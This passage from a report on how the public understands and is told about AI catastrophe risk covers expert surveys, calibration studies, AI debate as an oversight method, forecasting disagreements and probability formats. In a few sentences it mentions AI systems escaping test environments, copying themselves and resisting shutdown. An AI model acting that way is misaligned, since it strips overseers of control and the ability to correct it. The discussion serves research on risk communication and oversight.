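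| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | 97 | Views on AI's effect on society, safety testing and human control |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 | Support for developing, funding or banning AI |
| Grace and Young | About 570 | Probability of extinction or disempowerment |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Range of probability, confidence, priority |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 22 | Probability of existential catastrophe |
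| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Most and least compelling messages |

The closest approach to scoring people's answers comes from research on AI bias rather than catastrophe. In a pilot survey for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people rated nine statements about what AI is, read a one-sentence definition, and rated the statements again, and their understanding improved. Some items have clear answers, such as whether results from AI are always accurate, but others are disputed, such as whether AI can develop consciousness. One of the definitions told readers that AI lacks humanlike awareness. Scoring agreement with a disputed claim as understanding would be a serious mistake in a study of AI catastrophe, where the most important claims are all disputed.

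### The missing experiment

An experiment on accuracy would need questions with answers. It could use the parliamentary hearing again, with the alarmed Professor A and the sceptical Professor B. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four versions of the article:

| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | An article of the same length on an unrelated subject |
| One-sided | Professor A alone, or Professor B alone |
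| Equal-time | Both professors at equal length, in random order |
| Weight-of-evidence | Both professors, plus the median and range from a named expert survey |

Having half of the one-sided group hear only one professor and the other half hear only the other would show whether people follow whoever is speaking. Varying the order of the speakers would show whether the last one has more influence. The researchers should also write several articles for each version, so that one badly written text can't determine the result.

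Participants would estimate the chances that AI causes human extinction and that it kills a tenth of humanity, each by 2050 and by 2100. Half would answer in percentages and half as "1 in X", because the public's answers in the two formats have differed widely. An effect that appears in only one format may reflect how people use numbers more than what they believe. Asking about two outcomes and two dates would help check whether participants' estimates are consistent with each other. The study would need a separate question to measure worry.

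Knowing what people believed beforehand would help, but asking them may fix a number in their minds that they then defend. The researchers could ask half of the participants for an estimate before they read the message, and compare the two halves afterwards.

The researchers could score one answer immediately, by asking participants what they think the median AI researcher said in the named survey.

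Measuring forecasting accuracy requires a second set of articles about disputes between experts that will be settled within a year. These could include whether an AI system will pass a particular test, a government will enact a particular law, or a company will report that a model has escaped its controls. Participants would read about these disputes in the same four versions and give probabilities, and a year later the researchers would calculate Brier scores. Rosenberg and colleagues' project is a useful precedent because its participants also forecast the answers to AI questions that resolve by 2030.

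The number of questions matters as much as the number of people. Suppose every event in the set has a true chance of 20%, the control group says 20%, and an alarming article leads another group to say 30%. The alarmed group will get the better score whenever more than a quarter of the events happen. That would occur by luck about 32% of the time with ten independent questions, 19% with 50, and 3% with 200. Recruiting more participants would not reduce this problem, because they would all be answering about the same events. The set should also include questions on which the reassuring expert is likely to be right. Otherwise, the test will favor alarming or reassuring messages depending on which events happen that year.

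To detect a difference in accuracy of $d$ standard deviations between two versions, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Detecting a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per version, or 6,300 in total, well below the 10,800 whom Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

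The researchers should ask the same questions again after about three months, because the effects of *The Day After* on people's thoughts about nuclear war faded within weeks. This would raise the cost, since the study would need about 12,500 participants at the start if half did not return. Those who return may be unusually interested in AI, so the researchers would have to compare their first answers with those of the people who dropped out.

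A slower version could replace the articles with days of discussion. Stanford has run a deliberation on rules for AI systems that make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups for both samples. Researchers could easily add forecasts to that design, although several hundred people would be enough to detect only fairly large effects.

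The 2022 tournament suggested that better one-year forecasts would not guarantee better estimates of extinction risk. Readers might judge a familiar kind of dispute well and an unprecedented one badly. But a version of a catastrophe story that made readers worse at one-year forecasts and led them to misjudge what experts think would still be a poor choice.

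## Does weighing arguments on both sides make estimates more accurate?

Studies of quiz answers, world events and disputed facts can measure accuracy, unlike most research on balanced messages, because their questions have right answers. In some of these studies, people made more accurate judgments after considering the case against their own view. Considering opposing arguments has helped much less with estimates of AI catastrophe.

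### Reasons against your own answer

People tend to be too sure of their answers to quiz questions. By 1980, psychologists had found that answers people thought 90% likely to be correct were right only about 75% of the time, and answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it.

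In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was right. For ten more questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both answers, and rated how strong each reason was. Their probabilities matched their success rate much better on these questions. Some overconfidence remained, mostly in answers they rated at 90% or higher.

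A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested the parts of this exercise separately. After choosing an answer, some participants wrote the best reason supporting it, some wrote the best reason against it, and others wrote one of each. Only those who wrote only a reason against their answer became reliably better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Those who wrote one of each improved slightly, but that could have been chance. In a follow-up, 44 people wrote a reason for each option before choosing, and their calibration did not improve.

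An article that quotes two professors also gives readers a reason on each side, so it may fail in the same way. Koriat and colleagues noticed that people who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it often made the opposing reason a minor qualification of the supporting one. In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of the main reason for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the main reason for the other answer. News readers don't have to invent the opposing reason, and a real opponent may give them a better one. But they can also skim over it, which is harder for someone who has to write it down.

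The gains were modest even on quiz questions. In the second experiment, the typical gap between stated probability and success rate was about 12 percentage points for ordinary answers and 10 or 11 when people wrote any kind of reason. The second figure includes the two kinds of writing that did little or nothing, so writing an opposing reason probably helped more than it suggests.

Later research shows more clearly that people neglect opposing evidence than that prompting them to consider it makes their estimates more accurate. *Known Unknowns* (2015) notes that many studies have found people focusing on evidence for whichever hypothesis they have in mind. It suggests that this may have made observers too sure that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, after the Bush administration promoted the idea. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers wrote down reasons why they might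 not achieve their goals in a case, but this did not improve the calibration of their predictions. Perhaps lawyers already routinely think about the other side's arguments, or find it hard to doubt a case they have agreed to fight.

The technique also depends on people being overconfident to begin with. Gigerenzer et al. argue that overconfidence can appear, disappear or reverse, depending on the test conditions. Part of the improvement that Koriat and colleagues found came from lower confidence, which would worsen the calibration of someone who is already underconfident.

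Thinking of reasons against one's own view can make estimates of rare events less accurate. Someone who correctly gives a flood a 1% chance might raise that to 5% after thinking hard about how it could happen. On AI catastrophe, the exercise would probably raise the estimate of a reader who says one in a million and lower that of a reader who says 95%. It is hard to say what it should do to an estimate of 5%, because some informed people think that figure is too high and others think it is too low.

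### What an hour of training did for forecasters

In the 2010s, the American intelligence community sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for the answers to questions about world events, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Researchers at the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, trained some of their forecasters for less than an hour a year. Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that the trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than an untrained control group over four years.

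For comparison, suppose a forecaster says 80% for events that happen 60% of the time. Saying 75% instead would improve the expected score by about 6%, and saying 70% would improve it by about 11%. Either would be a useful gain from an hour's work, but the forecaster would still be overconfident.

Mellers et al. (2014) report that training in probability improved forecasters' calibration and resolution, so they became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, not just more cautious. Working in teams and placing the best forecasters together had the same benefits.

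It is less clear how much of this came from weighing both sides. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that volunteers learned either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training taught them to question assumptions and consider the best and worst cases, which resembles writing down reasons against one's own view. But it also taught them to make the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Chang and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which parts of the training worked.

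The volunteers could also learn from their mistakes, since most of their questions were resolved within months. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had earlier given people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with feedback on their calibration after each. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. The tournament training did help with a wide range of political questions, so some lessons evidently transfer, but it is much more doubtful that they help people estimate the chance that something unprecedented will happen by 2100.

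### Judging a debate between two AI systems

AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If two systems argue for opposite answers, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a person who couldn't find the right answer alone might recognise it. Debate experiments also test the effect of giving both sides equal time, using questions with known answers.

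*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, including claims about how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones, and rated their confidence. They then questioned either two copies of the AI model GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a side chosen at random. All the copies had reference sources to cite. Afterwards, participants judged the claim again.

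*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on less familiar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the debate version, participants read a written exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which took three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject.

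| Source | What people heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AI debaters, with a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

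In both studies, people judged more accurately after a debate, but not after hearing a single adviser. In the COVID-19 study, accuracy rose by about seven points after the debate among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. The published version, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds human judgments of climate claims and reports a 4% to 10% advantage for debate over a single adviser across the two topics.

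The larger gain in the study by Carro and colleagues, 16 points, is less impressive than it looks. Participants who read a debate began below 50% accuracy, so random guessing afterwards would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. When the researchers tested people on a related claim instead of the one debated, 58.4% were right, which could have been chance. The COVID-19 result is more convincing because those participants started well above 50%.

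Rahman and colleagues found that a single adviser could mislead people. When it argued for a false answer to people who had been right, about half changed their minds. When it argued for the true answer to people who had been wrong, three-quarters did. People could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but a persuasive adviser changed many minds either way. The newcomers who raised their estimates after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard may have responded similarly, although Soares did face prepared objections.

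The debate also helped people judge how much to trust their own answers. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a single adviser. The scores may exaggerate the errors, because participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and someone who chose 20 probably meant "unsure" rather than "80% likely to be wrong".

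People were still overconfident after hearing both sides. Among participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points with one adviser and by about 10 with a debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in that analysis, so their confidence was somewhat informative.

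When Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate they had read, accuracy did not improve. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining people's separate votes worked better, so the organisers of a citizens' panel on AI might get more accurate answers by collecting members' private estimates after the expert debate than by asking them to agree on one.

### Why the 2023 forecasters stayed apart

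Arguments had a much better chance of changing people's estimates of AI catastrophe in Rosenberg and colleagues' study than in any news article. The study included 11 sceptics, who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The organisers also chose 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that would change their minds.

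The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, were almost as far apart as their first ones.

Only one of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates mentioned learning something about the underlying evidence, in this case how often other species died out after humans appeared. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they did not clearly move towards the concerned group.

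The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 possible questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and the lack of one by 2030 would reassure the concerned group. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

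No question was likely to close most of the gap, because the sceptics' estimates were so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of later raising their estimate to 1% or higher, since a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. A surprising event might change that person's estimate a lot, but they must think the event improbable.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. Different expectations about the longer run explained much more of it than different expectations about the next few years, which explained little. Misunderstanding was not the main explanation.

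| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

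Both groups expected powerful AI this century, and both saw a large chance that it would eventually go very badly. They disagreed mainly about how soon. A reader who sees only the two estimates, 0.12% and 20%, could easily think the sceptics consider AI safe, but one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The remaining explanation is that the two groups have different worldviews, which may also affect how they interpret evidence. When considering an AI system that resists being switched off, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless incident that met the wording of the question.

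The groups may have reasoned well even though they failed to agree. Suppose both learn a fact that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Someone at 25% should move to 40%, and someone at 0.1% should move to 0.2%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40. Still, one might expect people who respect their opponents' judgment to give it some weight, and most of these participants gave it very little.

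The choice of participants may also have made agreement less likely. The organisers picked people because they strongly disagreed, so the participants had probably heard many of the main arguments already.

### When hearing both sides helps

Debate seems to help most when one side has better evidence and can show it. For example, a debater defending a true claim about masks can cite a study that an opponent has trouble explaining away. In Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate did not consistently beat unaided judging when the debaters had no extra information. One study in the review found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer.

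The professors in a news story about extinction by AI know more than their readers about how AI systems work, but neither has shown they can estimate the risk better. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the tournament questions that had resolved by 2025. Readers can judge which professor argues better, but that is only weak evidence of whose probability is closer to the truth.

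Effort matters too, though the research doesn't show that writing arguments helps and reading them doesn't. Carro and colleagues' participants improved after only reading a debate, while Koriat and colleagues' volunteers wrote a reason on each side and did not improve. The quality of the opposing argument may explain the difference, since a debater who wants to win puts more effort into it than someone filling in a form.

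When a question has no answer that readers can check, a debate may change how sure they feel without making them more accurate. Newcomers at the Harvard event became more confident and more worried, and the citizens who deliberated on nuclear power changed their votes, but neither change was checked against an outcome. Rising confidence is poor evidence of accuracy, because in the COVID-19 study people who stayed wrong also became more confident.

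A reporter can still use debate for questions that have answers. The two professors could argue about whether current AI systems can copy themselves or evade shutdown, what safety tests have found, or how often laboratories have lost control of a system. Readers could then use that evidence to estimate the probability of extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theoretical arguments would, so a debate about an incident such as the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment might influence people who were not swayed by 80 hours of theory.

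## Which ways of stating a risk are understood best?

Readers may come away with different ideas of the same risk depending on how an article states it, even if each version is accurate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3%. An article could call that "very unlikely", write it as 3% or 1 in 33, or add that half of the experts gave figures between 0.25% and 12%. Researchers have tested most of these formats on climate forecasts, diseases and official statistics, but apparently not on AI catastrophe. Some checked whether people understood the probability, while others measured how risky it felt or how much people trusted it.

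### Words

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses fixed terms for probabilities and defines them in an appendix. Verma, Howgego and Padma list "very likely" as more than 90%, "unlikely" as less than 33%, "very unlikely" as less than 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as less than 1%.

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what these terms meant in sentences from the panel's reports. Fordham University reports that only a small minority took "very likely" to mean more than 90%, and most put it at around 70%. Overall, 27% of people interpreted the terms as the panel intended. That rose to 40% when the researchers printed the numbers beside the words, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

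The numbers helped most with the extreme terms, where they doubled the share of correct answers. But three in five people misread the terms even with the definitions in front of them. One of the researchers said people let their opinions influence their answers. A reader who doubts climate science may have reported their own estimate instead of the panel's.

People tended to interpret every term as closer to 50% than the panel meant, underestimating the high probabilities and overestimating the low ones. If they do the same with AI, an expert who says "very unlikely" and means 3% will be understood to mean a larger risk. The panel's vocabulary also has only one term for everything below 1%, so "exceptionally unlikely" would describe both the sceptics' 0.12% and the public's one in 30 million.

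Teigen's experiments with share prices suggested that it also matters whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. The panel recommends "unlikely" over "a small probability" for outcomes it doesn't expect. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) criticise this advice in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. "AI catastrophe is unlikely" and "there is a small chance of AI catastrophe" could both describe a 3% risk, but the first draws attention to the 97% chance that catastrophe won't happen.

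### Percentages and frequencies

Numbers are less vague than words, but the same number can feel larger or smaller depending on how a writer presents it. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports experiments in which people saw the same risk as a percentage, as "x in 100", as "x in 1000" or as "1 in x". Compared with the percentage, the other three raised perceived risk by 11, 13 and 30 points respectively. The gap between formats seemed to narrow at 0.1%, the smallest risk in that comparison, so the effect may be weaker for very small probabilities.

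Psychologists often explain such differences by saying that people notice the first number more than the second. Emotion may also play a part, because violent patients are easier to picture than a percentage. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* cites research in which the danger sounded greater when people were told that "of every 100 patients, ten" would commit violence than when they were told of a 10% chance of violence.

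These results come from people reading a risk. In the tournament's public survey, people wrote the number themselves, and the "1 in X" format went with far smaller estimates of extinction risk. A reporter who turns an expert's 3% into "1 in 33" probably makes the risk feel larger, because readers may imagine being that one person, even though a pollster who asks for "1 in X" may get smaller answers.

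Two equivalent ways of stating a risk can feel different, but neither feeling is more accurate. Putting estimates in different formats side by side is a mistake, because a reader could find it hard to compare "1 in 5" with "0.12%". Writing them as "2,000 in 10,000" and "12 in 10,000" makes it easy to see how far apart the experts are.

Frequencies also have the advantage of making the writer say what is being counted. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write information for patients, contrasts "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" with "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves out the group and the period. According to the guide, a percentage is just as clear as a frequency if it includes those details, as in "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes".

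Human extinction has no such group, because there is only one humanity. Saying that AI would kill everyone in 3 of 100 worlds like ours might make a personal judgment look like a count. A writer can still state the outcome, the deadline and who made the estimate. Several of the figures that circulated alongside Evan Hubinger's in September 2026 had no deadline.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that viewers misunderstand even a clearly worded figure. When a strategist says on television that it is 50/50 whether AI destroys humanity by mid-century, the average viewer takes this as an estimate of how likely it is, although it only expresses the strategist's confidence. The distinction is less sharp than that, since a weather forecaster's 30% also expresses confidence. But the forecaster, unlike the strategist, has a long record that anyone can check, so an article should say when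 no such record exists.

Writers should also prefer absolute changes in risk to relative ones. "This law would halve the risk of AI catastrophe" means a cut of ten percentage points to someone who believes the concerned experts' estimate of 20%, but only 0.06 of a percentage point to someone who believes the sceptics.

### Comparisons for small probabilities

People often treat small probabilities as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes laboratory experiments in which many people bid nothing for insurance or a warranty, apparently because the chance of a loss seemed too small to matter. Businesses can do the same. Before the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, firms in the industry thought such an accident so unlikely that they ignored the possibility.

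Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when given the probability of a serious accident, along with comparisons such as the risk of dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to do this, in particular comparison scenarios that are placed on the probability scale and draw on feelings about risk that people already have.

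Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability, which is how easily someone can judge whether a number is good or bad. Most people don't know whether one in a million is a high or low accident risk for a chemical plant. Seeing it between a more common risk and a rarer one helps them judge. The students who compared medical treatments side by side, and mostly ranked them by lives saved, could also judge each number against others.

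Readers usually need more than one comparison to understand the size of a risk. Axios remarked that almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Readers can see from this that 10% is a lot, but a 1% chance would also keep them off the plane. They need at least one other example to see that 10% is ten times as bad as 1%.

The choice of examples can also push readers towards a particular answer. The rare events listed in the tournament's public survey may partly explain why its median estimate of extinction by AI fell so low. A reporter who compares AI catastrophe only with lightning, or only with car crashes, risks telling readers how worried to feel. It is safer to include one event more likely than the estimate and one less likely.

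### Ranges

A range is a natural way to show that experts are unsure, but officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. For unemployment, one group saw only an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Only the caveat reduced trust by a statistically significant amount.

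Across four experiments that van der Bles and colleagues combined, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range made almost no difference to trust in the source. In their fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain. In the online experiments, the word "estimated" alone did not convey uncertainty. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results for ranges in a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people.

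These experiments were large and their results consistent, but they mainly measured trust. In one of them, people may not have used the ranges much. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers thought the figure about equally uncertain. The researchers suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide or narrow, the same problem Kunreuther and colleagues found with small probabilities.

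The ranges for AI are also far wider. The top of the unemployment range was 10% above the bottom, while in the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk, the highest was 48 times the lowest. A range that wide might reduce trust more, or lead readers to conclude that nobody knows anything.

A range also doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people's assumptions about this vary a great deal. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, some people assumed that all the values were equally likely, about as many thought the middle ones were more likely, and a few thought the extremes were. When a best estimate and a confidence level were added, fewer people assumed that the values were all equally likely or that the extremes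 were more likely.

Later studies by the same team found that people's motives and worldviews affected which part of a range they thought most likely, even after the researchers accounted for skill with numbers. So a supporter of AI regulation might read "0.25% to 12%" as "up to 12%", and an opponent might read it as "as little as 0.25%". Printing the median of 3% beside the range should discourage both readings. In the studies, a graph of the correct distribution reduced the bias. But a graph of AI risk could show only how the experts' answers were spread, because nobody knows how likely each value is to be the true probability.

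Ranges also protect the people who give them. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) gave people mock intelligence reports with either a single probability or a range. People who judged a forecast in hindsight tended to blame forecasters less and find them more credible if they had given a range. That is fair to an honest forecaster who was unsure, but it also rewards vagueness, since hardly any outcome would embarrass someone who had said "between 0.12% and 20%".

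### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

In early 2025, journalists had to report a small probability of disaster that changed almost daily. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across and large enough to devastate a city, on 27 December 2024. In a review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) reports that the first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. By 28 January, three teams had independently put the chance at 1% or more, the level at which NASA must notify other agencies. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and a post by the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) give the later figures.

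| Date in 2025 | Agency | Chance of impact | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | NASA | 2.3% | 1 in 43 |
| 18 February | ESA | 2.8% | 1 in 36 |
| 18 February | NASA | 3.1% | 1 in 32 |
| 19 February | NASA | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| 20 February | NASA | 0.28% | 1 in 357 |
| Late February | NASA | 0.004% | 1 in 25,000 |

The 3.1% figure was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Scientific American gave it both as a percentage and as one in 32, and called the asteroid the most threatening ever forecast to hit the Earth. AFP (2025) quoted Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, who was not panicking and expected the probability to rise slightly before dropping rapidly.

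Astronomers could announce a 3.1% chance of impact while expecting it to fall to zero because of how they calculate the probability. They work out the region of space where the asteroid could be on the day, and the probability depends on how much of that region the Earth fills. Each night's observations shrink the region, so, as ESA explained, the probability rises for as long as the Earth stays inside it and quickly drops to zero once the Earth falls outside. On 22 January, the region extended about 3.4 million kilometres either side of the best estimate and the probability was 0.5%. By 18 February, it extended about 460,000 kilometres and the probability was 3.1%.

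The rise therefore did not mean that the asteroid was getting more dangerous, although a reader who saw 1%, then 2.3%, then 3.1% could easily have thought so. Slides that the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) presented on 4 February were a better guide. They showed that the probability, then 1.6%, would probably fall below 0.1% but could exceed 20% in the worst case. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of it ever reaching 20% was at most 8%, because at least a fifth of the cases that reached 20% would end in an impact, and only 1.6% of all cases would. "Probably zero within weeks, with a small chance of something much worse" is a more useful message than 3.1% alone.

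The evidence that people misunderstood the asteroid's odds is anecdotal. Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* gives its writer's recollection that the public got accurate information, but that people's questions showed they did not always understand what it meant. Some may also have concluded that the warning had been wrong when the probability fell almost to zero, although about 97 out of 100 asteroids with a 3.1% chance of impact should miss.

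An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe may change for different reasons. The asteroid's probability was calculated from measured positions and the laws of motion, and new observations were certain to narrow it down. No comparable observations will do this for AI, and even the best questions from Rosenberg and colleagues' project would have narrowed the disagreement only slightly. When a median estimate moves from 5% to 10%, a reporter should say whether experts learned something new, whether different experts answered, or whether the question changed.

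### Belief and Plausibility

A single percentage doesn't show how well a risk is understood. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes adding two numbers that do, called belief and plausibility. They come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

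Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen faces could have stars too. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

An expert's view of AI catastrophe can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty of catastrophe ($C$), the certainty of no catastrophe ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). From these,

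$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = 1 - N, \qquad p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

where $p$ is the probability. Two experts with very different views can then give the same probability.

| | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with three unseen faces | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert who claims full knowledge | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
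| Expert who claims almost no knowledge | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts could both put the risk of catastrophe at 25% in a survey. One thinks the only remaining uncertainty is chance, while the other has hardly any evidence and judges from it that the odds are three to one against catastrophe. A government might sensibly prepare for the disaster in both cases, and also pay for more research in the second.

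The same approach might clarify disagreements. Lohn shows that a sceptic who says 0.1% and a concerned expert who says 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptic has much more evidence against it. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody has asked real experts the extra questions, so we don't know whether they disagree in this way.

The main objection is that there is no evidence that ordinary readers would understand the two numbers. Lohn reports no test with members of the public and relies on the words being familiar, but that familiarity could mislead readers. In everyday speech, a plausible event is one that might well happen, so many readers would probably take "99.7% plausible" to mean that catastrophe is nearly certain, when it means only that the expert has almost no evidence against it. In Robert Böhm's experiment, the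 similar "not ruled out" statement about vaccines and autism led people to see more risk. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but this could happen because people misread them.

The calculations also depend on assumptions. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn accepts that this variation is an important shortcoming. The formula for the probability ignores the unknown part. An analyst could instead split that part evenly between the two outcomes, which would give the die a 42% chance of a star and the second expert's catastrophe a 50% chance.

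Asking experts for a Belief and a Plausibility instead of a single probability doesn't make their estimates better founded. Lohn warns that they would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had more practice at giving probabilities. The numbers would also be hard to check, because almost no record of outcomes could show that someone was wrong to give every event on a long list a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A minister weighing the cost of a precaution against the probability of disaster would have to decide which number to use.

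Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions may be more useful than the numbers based on them. A reporter can ask both and print the answers in plain language without calculating anything.

### One estimate in five forms

The LEAP panel's conditional estimates are a good test case for comparing formats. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For someone who gives slow progress a 75% chance and rapid progress a 25% chance, the overall risk is 4%.

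A reporter could then write any of these sentences.

| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare percentage | There is a 4% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. |
| "1 in X" with comparisons | The chance is about 1 in 25. That is slightly more than the peak chance of an impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 (1 in 32) and much less than the chance of rolling a six (1 in 6). |
| Conditional pair | The chance is about 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. |
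| Spread of expert opinion | Estimates vary. In 2022, the median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. |
| Belief and Plausibility | Belief in a catastrophe is 0.4% and its Plausibility is 90.4%, *assuming that 90% of the relevant evidence is missing*. |

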